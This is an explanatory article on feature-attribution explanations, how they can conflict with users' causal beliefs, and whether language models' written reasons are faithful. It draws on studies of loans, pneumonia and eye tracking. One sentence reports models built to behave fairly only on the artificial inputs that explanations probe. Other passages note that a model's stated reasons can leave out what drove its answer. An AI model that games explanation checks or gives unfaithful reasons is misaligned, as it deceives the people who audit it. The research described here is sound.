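# Explanations and conflicts between an AI model's learned relations and people's prior beliefs

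## What does it mean for a model and a person to disagree about what matters?

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use predictive models to help their staff decide individual cases, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient has the flu. Staff usually have their own views about what drives the outcome, and those views sometimes contradict the model. For example, a loan officer may believe that a certain fact about an applicant makes default more likely, while the model predicts a lower risk when that fact is present. Researchers in explainable AI, the study of methods for showing why a model gave a particular output, ask what happens when an explanation reveals such a disagreement to the person. The person might give up a mistaken belief or notice that the model is wrong. The decision might also get worse, as Wan, Belo and colleagues found in *The Duet of Representations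 and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024), a field experiment with job counselors.

A predictive model takes a fixed list of facts about a case, called features, and estimates something not yet known. For a loan application, the features might be the applicant's income, existing debts and years in the current job, and the output might be a 12 percent risk of default. A training procedure determines how the features combine by adjusting the model until its predictions fit past cases with known outcomes. If people with long job tenure defaulted less often in those cases, the predicted risk will tend to fall as tenure rises. That dependence, with its direction and strength, is a learned relation. It reflects a pattern in the data that may have little to do with tenure itself. People who have held a job for a long time tend to be older, for example, and may have more savings.

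In the cases considered here, the model advises and a person decides. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes this as a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge. The loan officer sees the 12 percent and can accept it or override it with their own judgment. Trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation, while reliance is what the person does with the system's advice in each case. An officer can distrust a model and still have to rely on it.

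### How feature attribution works

With only a prediction of 12 percent, the officer can dispute nothing but the number. Feature attribution adds a list of figures showing how much each feature raised or lowered that prediction. SHAP and LIME are the two most widely adopted methods, according to *From XAI to Stories* (2026).

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for a given case and its average prediction.

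*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a toy model that scores a patient's risk of a disease from two features, fever and cough. The score is 80 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 20. A patient with both symptoms scores 60 points above that average, and SHAP divides those 60 points between the two features.

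Start from the average and reveal the features one at a time. Suppose fever comes first. Half of the patients with a fever also have a cough, so their average score is 40. Learning about the fever has moved the expected score from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough then moves it from 40 to 80. If cough comes first, the shares swap. There is no good reason to prefer either order, so SHAP takes the average:

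| Order of revealing | Fever's share | Cough's share |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 20 | 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 40 | 20 |
| Average (the SHAP values) | 30 | 30 |

The two contributions sum to 60, which is the prediction minus the average prediction. Three features would have six possible orders, and ten would have more than three million. The general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

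where $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ is a group of features already revealed, and $f_x(S)$ is the model's average prediction over cases that match this one on the features in $S$. The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$.

A second toy model shows why the averaging is needed. Lundberg and colleagues add 10 points to the score whenever the patient has a cough, so cough now matters more than fever. The average score rises to 25 and our patient's score to 90. SHAP gives fever 30 points and cough 35. An older method uses only the order in which the model checks the features, and it wrongly gives fever more points than cough, 40 to 25. Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first model to 34 online participants and asked how they would divide its 60 points.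 The most common answer was an even split.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of the case and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real case most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Unlike SHAP's contributions, they do not add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, which *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists as a limitation of LIME.

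Both methods describe how the model behaves, but people can easily read more into them. In the toy model, fever contributed 30 points, but removing it would lower the score by 80, because a patient with a cough and no fever would score 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists treating a contribution as the effect of changing a feature among errors from published papers, along with the stronger claim that the feature caused the prediction. Standard attribution methods support neither interpretation without strong extra assumptions about how the data were generated. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found problematic interpretations in 42.5 percent of a sample of business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. Ordinary users make similar mistakes. Four participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) took the sign of a feature's current contribution as evidence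 of which way to change that feature. Similarly, a loan officer who sees that long tenure took four points off an applicant's risk may well read this as a claim that staying in a job makes people repay, which can conflict with what the officer already believes about why people repay.

### Two representations of one task

Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, expected people to compare a model's explanations with their prior knowledge. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor would check that list against prior medical knowledge and accept or reject the prediction accordingly.

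Wan and colleagues use $R_h$ for the person's own representation of the task, which is a simple picture of which features lead to which outcome. The person has this picture before using the model. They use $R_a$ for the representation that the person attributes to the model. A person can form this belief about the model without any explanation. For example, an officer who has seen enough predictions may conclude that long tenure lowers the predicted risk.

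The function that the model actually computes is a third thing, $h$, and it is often far too complicated for anyone to keep in mind. An explanation method $\psi$ turns it into something short enough to read:

$$R_a = \psi(h), \qquad |R_a| < |h|$$

The second part is that the explanation is sparser than the function, for instance because it mentions fewer features. This compression loses information, as the toy model shows. In $h$, neither symptom raises the score without the other. "Fever 30, cough 30" leaves that out, and a reader could easily conclude that a fever alone would add 30 points. A doctor might then object to the explanation but not to the function it describes.

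A conflict arises when $R_h$ and $R_a$ send the same feature value to opposite outcomes. Wan and colleagues offer "longer job tenure leads to a lower risk of loan default" as something a person might read into a model's predictions. Suppose the officer has seen a local factory close, and its longest-serving workers fail to find new jobs and miss their payments. An applicant comes in with twenty years at one employer. Then

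$$R_a: \{\text{tenure} = \text{long}\} \mapsto \text{repays}, \qquad R_h: \{\text{tenure} = \text{long}\} \mapsto \text{defaults}$$

and the two conflict on tenure. Nothing in the definition depends on who is right. The officer may know something about the local economy that the training data missed, or may be generalizing from a dozen sad cases.

Conflicts over weight are less dramatic than conflicts over direction, and probably more common. The officer and the model can agree that a higher income lowers the risk, while the officer regards income as close to decisive and the explanation gives it two points out of forty. If the officer has never thought about a feature, there is no prior belief to conflict with, although the explanation may well create one.

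### Disagreeing about the answer and disagreeing about the reasons

A person and a model can give the same answer and still disagree about how much a feature matters. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions with a model's help. Half of them predicted whether a person earned more or less than 50,000 dollars a year. One participant made the same prediction as the model, then looked at the explanation and was "surprised by the magnitude" of the weight on age.

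Another participant rejected the model's prediction for a truck driver. The participant reasoned that drivers who haul private goods earn a lot because the job is tough, and said, "so I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." This participant drew on their own knowledge of the occupation to dispute the prediction, without disputing the model's weights.

A person can accept every line of an explanation and still reject the model's answer. Our loan officer may agree that income, debts and tenure affect the risk as the explanation shows, and refuse the loan anyway because the applicant has mentioned a pending lawsuit, which is not one of the model's features.

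*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately separates the two kinds of disagreement, using moral advice instead of prediction. For example, someone who puts the people close to them first might ask a chatbot whether to take a promotion or keep more time with their kids. The chatbot could recommend keeping the family time because being present is how you care for children. It could make the same recommendation because saying no now leaves the person free for a bigger offer later, which gives them the answer they favor for a reason they don't share. Or it could recommend the promotion because the extra money will look after the family in the long run, which gives them the opposite answer for a reason they do share.

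The researchers showed 121 people three such advisors on each of eight dilemmas, and matched the advisors to each person's scores on a values questionnaire. Asked which advisor they would want to ask, participants picked the one that shared their reason but gave the opposite answer 40 percent of the time. They picked the advisor that shared only their answer about ten percentage points less often, and the one that shared both about eight points less often. The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the advisors new tasks.

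I would not apply these percentages to loan decisions, where repayment is a matter of fact and the reasons are features instead of values. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's favored answer from the questionnaire, so some of the "opposite" recommendations may have matched what the person would have done. The study does show that a reply can match a person's measured values on one dimension but not the other, and that people respond to the difference.

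The same gap appears when researchers compare language models with human judges. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) measured how often models gave the same ethical verdicts as the majority of human annotators and, separately, how far the models' stated reasons were from the annotators' reasons. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini matched the human verdicts at nearly the same rate, but Gemini's stated reasons were substantially further from the human ones. A model's stated reasons may differ from whatever produced its verdicts.

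### What people already believe about causes

The person's side of a conflict, $R_h$, tends to follow a pattern. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews experiments on how people picture cause and effect. One influential proposal, by Lu and colleagues (2008), is that people come to a new problem expecting few causes, each of them strong. A formal model that started with this expectation and was updated with the data participants had seen fitted their judgments better than one that started with no preference among causal strengths.

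In 2015, Yeung and Griffiths tried to measure people's starting expectations more directly, using a procedure in which answers should move toward those expectations over repeated rounds. Their results supported the earlier claim that people expect a main cause to produce its effect almost every time, but not the claim that people expect other causes to be weak when the main one is strong. How strongly people expect causes to be near-certain also varies from one person to the next, though it seems stable within a person.

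People's understanding of causes is also coarse. It captures the broad pattern but leaves out most of the mechanism. People often don't notice these gaps, a failure psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They seem content with a coarse account, and may even prefer one when the task doesn't require more detail.

If loan officers think this way too, they should often disagree with the model about weight, even where they agree on direction. Someone who expects one nearly decisive cause will find a list of six modest contributions odd. This is an extrapolation, though, because many of the experiments use small artificial systems with two or three variables. Starting expectations also count for less as evidence accumulates, and an experienced officer has seen many loans.

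Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that simple beliefs can contradict expert ones. Ambuehl and colleagues describe survey research on inflation in which households gave simpler and more fragmented accounts than experts did. In another survey they cover, 60 percent of Americans believed that high interest rates cause high inflation, and supported rate cuts to fight it. Most experts predict the opposite. The households reason, plausibly, that firms raise their prices to cover higher borrowing costs, while the experts are thinking of how higher rates reduce demand.

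## When the two disagree, which of them is wrong?

A conflict between a person and a model doesn't show which of them should change. For example, the loan officer who saw a factory close thinks long tenure makes default more likely, while the model's predicted risk falls as tenure rises. At least five situations could cause that conflict.

| Source of the conflict | How it could arise over tenure | What needs correcting |
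|---|---|---|
| The person is mistaken | The officer remembers a dozen sad cases and forgets the many long-serving workers who repaid | The officer's belief |
| The model learned a misleading pattern | Only eight past applicants had forty years of tenure, and all eight happened to repay | The model |
| One speaks of prediction, the other of cause | Long-serving workers repay because they have savings, and staying in a job does nothing by itself | The use of the prediction |
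| Each is right about a different population or period | The model fits the whole country before the closure, and the officer knows the town after it | Where the bank applies the model |
| The explanation misreports the model | The model relies mostly on age, and the explanation gives the points to tenure | The explanation |

The officer would see the same screen in all five situations, with tenure listed among the features that lower the risk. Deferring to the model would fix the problem in the first row but could make things worse in the other four.

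### Mistaken people and misleading patterns

The simplest check is whether the model or the people predict better on new cases. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, made this kind of comparison using the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom died. In an earlier project, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges that made clinical sense to them. They divided age into ten bands, beginning with 18–39 and 40–54. The 2015 model instead learned a curve for each feature from the data. Its age curve stayed flat until about 50, so the experts' boundary at 40 marked no change in risk.

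The same kind of model did slightly worse when the researchers gave it the experts' bands. Its AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, dropped by about 0.01 from 0.857. This is only weak evidence against the experts, because cutting any smooth curve into steps loses some detail, whatever the experts believe.

The age curve also probably contained a mistake. Predicted risk fell above age 100, and the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) describe this as the model learning that age 105 is safer than age 95. Very few patients were over 95, and the error bars were wide enough that risk might not have fallen at all. Caruana and colleagues suspected overfitting, meaning that the model had learned chance patterns in its particular set of patients. A doctor who rejected this part of the curve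 would probably be right, although the researchers also considered that people who reach 100 may be unusually robust.

New data can expose an accident of this kind. Caruana and colleagues suggested training on another sample to see whether a similar jump in risk at age 86 came back. But a new sample would not expose a problem in how hospitals keep records. In the pneumonia data, 91 percent of patients had a heart rate of 0, because the records used 0 for "normal" or "not measured." No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model's curve over that range was not based on any data, and more records from the same hospitals would have had the same gap.

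### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The team also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. As Caruana (2017) recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, this system learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

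This seemed odd even without medical training, so the researchers raised it with the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals treat them as high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. This care was so effective that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

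Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Imagine 1,000 patients with asthma and 1,000 without, and assume that the patients treated at home are otherwise just as ill as those in intensive care:

| | Intensive care | Treated at home | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 950 patients, 6% die | 50 patients, 30% die | 7.2% |
| No asthma | 200 patients, 5% die | 800 patients, 12% die | 10.6% |

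Patients with asthma die more often than other patients under either treatment, but less often overall because nearly all of them get intensive care. A model whose features include asthma but not the treatment will reproduce the overall death rates in the last column. If a hospital used the model to send patients with asthma home, their death rate would rise from 7.2 percent to 30 percent.

The model and the doctors were therefore right about different quantities:

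$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) < P(\text{death} \mid \text{no asthma})$$

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\, do(\text{home})) > P(\text{death} \mid \text{no asthma},\, do(\text{home}))$$

The first line is a prediction that compares patients who received whatever care hospitals normally gave them. The second concerns the effect of a decision, where $do(\text{home})$ means that the hospital sends everyone home regardless of what it would usually have done. Testing the model on more patients would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the usual care too, and the learned relation would have failed only once a hospital acted on it.

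The team used logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features, instead of the neural networks. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could change that weight by hand. They knew of ways to repair a neural network too, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk.

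The readable model of 2015 again associated asthma with lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early, aggressive care explained these patterns too, and they recommended investigating before anyone edited the model.

Whether the asthma relation is a fault depends on how the model is used. As Caruana pointed out, an insurer predicting how many patients will survive should keep it, because it makes the forecast more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it.

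The case is persuasive, but the doctors' explanation was an informed judgment. Nobody tested it, since that would have meant withholding care from patients with asthma, which is unethical. The team also had to infer that the neural network had learned the asthma rule because they could not inspect the network directly. The specialists who caught the problem were at a project meeting, with time to think and no patient waiting.

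### How explanations make correlations look like causes

The doctors distinguished prediction from cause once they knew why the pattern existed. Ordinary users often don't, and an explanation can make them more likely to confuse the two. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this in two experiments with 364 people, using counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have had to differ for the model to make a different prediction.

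In the first experiment, 93 people considered how a friend called Tom could increase his salary. They rated nine features. Some of these plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree, and some seem irrelevant, such as owning an office plant. Others are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse. Tešić and Hahn randomly divided the participants into three groups:

- The control group (30 people) heard nothing about AI.
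- The prediction group (31 people) learned that an AI system used these features and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The explanation group (32 people) also read a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant.

Every participant then rated each feature from 0 to 100 on two main questions. The Expectation question asked whether employees with that feature would also have a higher salary. The Action question asked whether the participant would recommend that Tom acquire the feature to try to raise his salary. Someone can reasonably rate a penthouse high on the first question and low on the second.

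Hearing about the AI's prediction raised Expectation ratings, and the explanations had no detectable further effect (p = 0.36). The prediction alone had no detectable effect on Action ratings (p = 0.74), but the explanations raised them above those of both other groups (p < 0.001). People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend acting on a feature, even though they didn't consider it a better predictor. The exceptions were an advanced degree and the sector Tom worked in, which people already rated highly.

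The second experiment repeated this with 271 people and gave half of each group a warning. In the AI groups, the warning was that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with higher salary may not cause it. Among people who saw explanations, the warning reduced Action ratings (p = 0.01) to about the level of those who saw only the prediction.

However, in the pairwise tests that Tešić and Hahn report in an appendix, people given both an explanation and the warning still gave higher Action ratings than either control group. In this larger sample, the prediction alone had also raised Action ratings, and the warning did not detectably lower those ratings (p = 0.39). The warning seems to have removed the effect that the explanation added but not the effect of the prediction.

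Tešić and Hahn made up the features and the counterfactuals, so the experiment gave no evidence that an office plant raises anyone's salary. The effect in the first experiment was fairly small, and moving sliders to answer questions about an imaginary friend is very different from making real decisions. The researchers expect a larger effect on topics people know less about than salaries, but they didn't test this.

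People can make the same mistake when they read feature attributions. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) gives the example of an explanation that lists being 56 or older as a reason for a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. A job counselor who rejects the idea that age itself keeps people out of work might still accept that age and long-term unemployment are correlated.

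### Right about different people

The officer's town could support one belief and the bank's national data another. Hospital data can differ in the same way. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found that clinical models transferred well from academic hospitals to community hospitals, but not in the other direction. The data at one hospital also shifted when the number of certain blood tests changed.

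Changes over time can be much faster. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* tracked a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9 percent three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21 percent three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients.

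These counts show how quickly a model's behavior can change when its patients change, but we can't tell from them how many of the extra alerts were wrong, since the patients who remained in hospital may have been sicker. A nurse on a COVID ward might discount a fever that the model treats as a sign of sepsis, and both could be right about the patients they learned from.

People can also apply a belief about one outcome to another. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, being 86 instead of under 50 nearly doubled the odds of death, with other features held fixed. In their second model, which predicted whether patients of all ages would return to hospital within 30 days, old age raised the odds by only about 3 percent. A doctor who expects age to matter a great deal, as it does in the first model, would object to the second.

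### When the explanation misreports the model

So far the explanation has described the model correctly. But Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) showed in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that SHAP can mislead when features are correlated. Their argument applies to the first toy model, in which SHAP gave fever and cough 30 points each.

Suppose the hospital records cough twice, once from the nurse and once from the doctor, and the two entries always agree. The model makes exactly the same predictions as before, but SHAP now has three features to share the points among. Fever comes first in a third of the possible orders, where it adds 20 points. In all the others at least one cough entry has come before it, and fever adds 40:

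$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(20) + \tfrac{2}{3}(40) \approx 33.3$$

Each cough entry comes first in a third of the orders and adds 20 points. In another sixth it comes second, right after fever, and adds 40. In the remaining orders the other entry has already revealed the cough, so it adds nothing:

$$\phi_{\text{cough}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(40) \approx 13.3$$

| | Fever | Cough (nurse) | Cough (doctor) | Total |
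|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough recorded once | 30 | 30 | – | 60 |
| Cough recorded twice | 33.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 60 |

A doctor who believes the two symptoms matter equally would accept the first explanation and dispute the second, even though the predictions are the same in both. Adding the two cough entries together still gives 26.7 points instead of the original 30.

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but many overlap, as age, tenure and savings do. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović describe how this overlap could hide discrimination. If a model includes several features that depend on a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, some of the attribute's points can go to those features instead. The attribute then ranks lower and looks less important than it is.

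Kumar and colleagues call this version of SHAP conditional because it averages over cases that match on the revealed features. It can give points to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. The alternative they call interventional fills in the unrevealed features without regard to the revealed ones, so features the model ignores always get zero.

But the interventional version has to run the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in one job, so the explanation depends partly on how the model treats unrealistic cases. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, which made the models look fair in the explanations.

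Another proposal, by Frye and colleagues, is to reveal causes before their effects, so that a redundant effect gets no credit. But somebody has to decide which feature causes which, and that may be what the person and the model disagree about.

Explanations can also mislead for reasons other than correlation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability (2023)* proves that exact Shapley values, which SHAP is based on, can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and nonzero for one that is irrelevant. The proof does not establish how common such cases are in models that people use.

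### How wrong can an explanation be before people stop learning from it?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly varied how correct an explanation was. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve had an added peak or valley. Similar bumps appeared elsewhere by chance, so people needed the explanation, a colored band over the curve, to know where to look.

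For one group, the band covered exactly the right stretch. For the other three, the researchers moved it so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped that stretch. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Correctness of explanation | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
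|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive. Accuracy clearly fell between 85 and 70 percent. At 70 percent most people were already close to guessing, so making the explanation worse had little further effect. This suggests a threshold above 70 percent, but four levels are too few to locate it.

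Participants were poor judges of how much they had learned. In the 55 percent group, 37 percent still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent in the group with perfect explanations. Good predictions didn't guarantee understanding. Of the 23 people with perfect explanations who got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, only 12 could name the pattern.

Baer and colleagues chose an abstract task so that nobody would have relevant prior beliefs. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what a doctor would do with a partly wrong explanation of a familiar disease. Every group also saw an explanation, so they could not test whether a bad explanation is worse than none.

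### Do a language model's written reasons reflect what drove its answer?

Language models can generate explanations of their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to dispute than a list of numbers. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* stresses that a fluent, persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful, and describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

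A common test of whether an explanation is faithful changes one thing in the input. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness (2026)*, a model judges Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and explains that this seems generous. The researchers then add the word "secretly." A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the model's answer changes, and should not give it as a reason if the answer stays the same.

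In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested a different kind of reason. Rastogi had small open models choose among several candidates, such as films, and name what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected, then added the missing fact and asked again. In one case, a model rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film. An unrelated sentence of similar length made no difference.

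With three models and four options, the named fact changed the choice more often than an unrelated sentence did. Cases where only the named fact changed the choice outnumbered cases where only the unrelated sentence did by about 3.6 to 1. The difference was not statistically significant with six options, or with three other models. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile. These models are much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those.

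*A Positive Case for Faithfulness (2026)* found more encouraging results when it tested whether one model could predict another's behavior better after reading the other's explanations. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Written explanations evidently contain information about how a model decides. But as with Baer and colleagues' participants, better predictions don't prove that the reader has learned the true reason.

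Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me (2026)* describes an earlier study in which three such models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without this step. That study used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, which suggested the answer a user might favor. *Lie to Me* also reviews other work, which found that a model can appear faithful and still leave key factors out of its reasoning.

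The tests themselves are open to dispute. *From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* argues that existing methods don't suit these explanations, partly because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If Jordan's verdict changes after the researchers add "secretly," the word may have caused the change, or the model might have answered differently anyway. Rastogi avoided this problem by using settings that made the models repeat their answers exactly, but people don't normally use chatbots with those settings.

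## How does an explanation direct attention to the disputed feature?

Even an accurate explanation can hide a disagreement between the model and the person using it. A credit model may use dozens of features, and whoever designs the loan officer's screen decides how many to show, in what order, and with which colors and words. If the screen leaves out long tenure, the officer may never learn that the model counts it in the applicant's favor.

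### One applicant, three explanations

In an invented example, a loan applicant has spent twenty years with one employer. The applicant's predicted risk of default is 29 percent, which the bank classes as high, compared with an average of 20 percent. The table shows how many percentage points each of eight features added to or subtracted from that average, next to what the officer would have guessed.

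| Feature | Model's contribution | Officer's expectation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large existing debts | +9 | +8 | 1 |
| Missed payment last year | +7 | +8 | 1 |
| High income | −6 | −9 | 3 |
| Twenty years in current job | −5 | +6 | 11 |
| Large loan | +4 | +3 | 1 |
| Several recent credit applications | +3 | +1 | 2 |
| Age 52 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Owns a home | −1 | −6 | 5 |
| Total | +9 | +9 | |

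Both columns add up to 9 points, so the officer would also have put the risk at 29 percent. The officer and the model agree on the answer but not on the reasons, and they differ most over tenure. Now suppose the screen has room for only three features:

| Rule for choosing | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Largest contributions | Debts +9, missed payment +7, income −6 |
| Largest contributions toward the prediction | Debts +9, missed payment +7, large loan +4 |
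| Largest gaps from the officer's expectation | Tenure −5, home −1, income −6 |

The first two screens don't show tenure, so they give the officer almost nothing to dispute. Tenure makes the fourth-largest contribution, so the first screen would include it if the list were one feature longer. The second screen would leave it out however long the list, because that screen shows only features that push toward the prediction, and tenure lowers a risk that is predicted to be high. For an applicant with the same tenure and no debts, the predicted risk might be low, and the second screen could then list tenure first. The job counselors studied by Wan and colleagues had a screen of this second type, which listed the six features that did most to raise a high risk or to lower a low one.

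The third screen lists the disputed feature first. But all three features it lists lower the risk, so it would give the officer no reason for the high-risk prediction. This rule also requires knowing what the officer expects, which a bank normally wouldn't.

Some systems predict what the person is likely to think. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes one that predicts the person's likely answer and explains only how the AI's answer is better or worse. *Let people fail!* (2024) compares two methods for an AI assistant that advises people as they learn a task. One method picks the features that matter most to the advice. The other takes into account what the assistant predicts the person will do, and the researchers expected it to teach people the task's rules better and faster.

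The explanation method also affects which features a reader sees. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) prepared a prototype for interviews with 14 intensive-care clinicians. The prototype warned of a patient's decline and listed three main factors. They generated the list twice with different methods. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had set off the alarm at the top, and the second left it out. A clinician who disputed the role of that vital sign would have seen the conflict on only one of the two screens.

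The format of an explanation can also affect how long people take to decide. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation. The others saw how much each feature mattered, shown as colored highlights in the student's data table, a bar chart, or a written description. People who saw highlights took 1.9 times as long over the final choice as those who saw no explanation, compared with 3.2 times for the chart and 4.0 times for the text.

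When the AI disagreed with participants' first choice, the odds that they switched to its answer were 4.9 times as high with the chart and 6.5 times as high with the text, though both estimates are very imprecise. Highlights had no clear effect. Text takes longer to read, so these results don't show that words persuade better than colors. The researchers had also replaced the AI between rounds. The groups with highlights or no explanation saw suggestions the researchers had scripted in advance, while the chart and text groups saw a real model's output.

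### Why a contradicted feature might get too much weight

In the chain of effects that Wan and colleagues propose, a short list with a clear meaning draws attention to the features on it. If the person strongly believes that one of them has the opposite effect, the conflict makes that feature stand out even more. The person then has less attention left for everything else and overestimates the disputed feature's influence. They call this overestimation causal overattribution. They add that the conflict itself takes mental effort, which could also make the decision worse.

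In the loan example, an officer who sees "tenure −5" might start thinking about the closed factory and the workers who never found new jobs. The officer agrees with the model about debts and the missed payment, which together add 16 points, but might give them little weight in the decision.

The idea that attention affects causal judgments comes from social psychology. In 1975, Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske had observers sit around two people who were talking face to face. Observers behind one speaker could clearly see the other's face, and observers at the side could see both equally well. Everyone heard the same conversation, but those behind one speaker tended to say that the speaker they were facing had done more to steer it. Those at the side rated the two about equally.

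The seats changed only what people could easily see, so the experiment is good evidence for the last step of the chain, that looking at something can make it seem more like a cause. However, a seat doesn't contradict anyone's beliefs, so the experiment can't show whether a conflict attracts attention.

Wan and colleagues inferred the shift of attention from the counselors' decisions, which were less accurate when the explanation included the disputed feature. They did not measure where the counselors looked. Counselors who read all six features with equal care, and then trusted their own belief about the disputed one, could have made the same decisions.

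### What eye tracking has found

Other researchers have recorded where people look, usually with glasses that film the wearer's eyes. Their results support parts of the proposed chain.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 hospital staff, most of whom plan shifts as part of their job, reviewed an AI's suggestions for changing a schedule. Each person judged six suggestions with a brief reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing," and six without. The reasons raised the median share of viewing time spent on the advice from 18.8 to 23.7 percent and lowered the share spent on the schedule from 71.2 to 63.5 percent.

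This is the kind of displacement that Wan and colleagues describe, although here it was between areas of the screen. The longer text alone could account for some of it. The displacement made no detectable difference to how many suggestions people accepted, which averaged 4.4 of six without reasons and 4.5 with them. A few participants never noticed the reasons, which appeared in gray type. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on decisions.

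Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, studied how a conflict affects attention by putting 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation beside it, and could change their doses. The researchers made some recommendations unsafe, and these presumably conflicted with the doses the physicians had just chosen.

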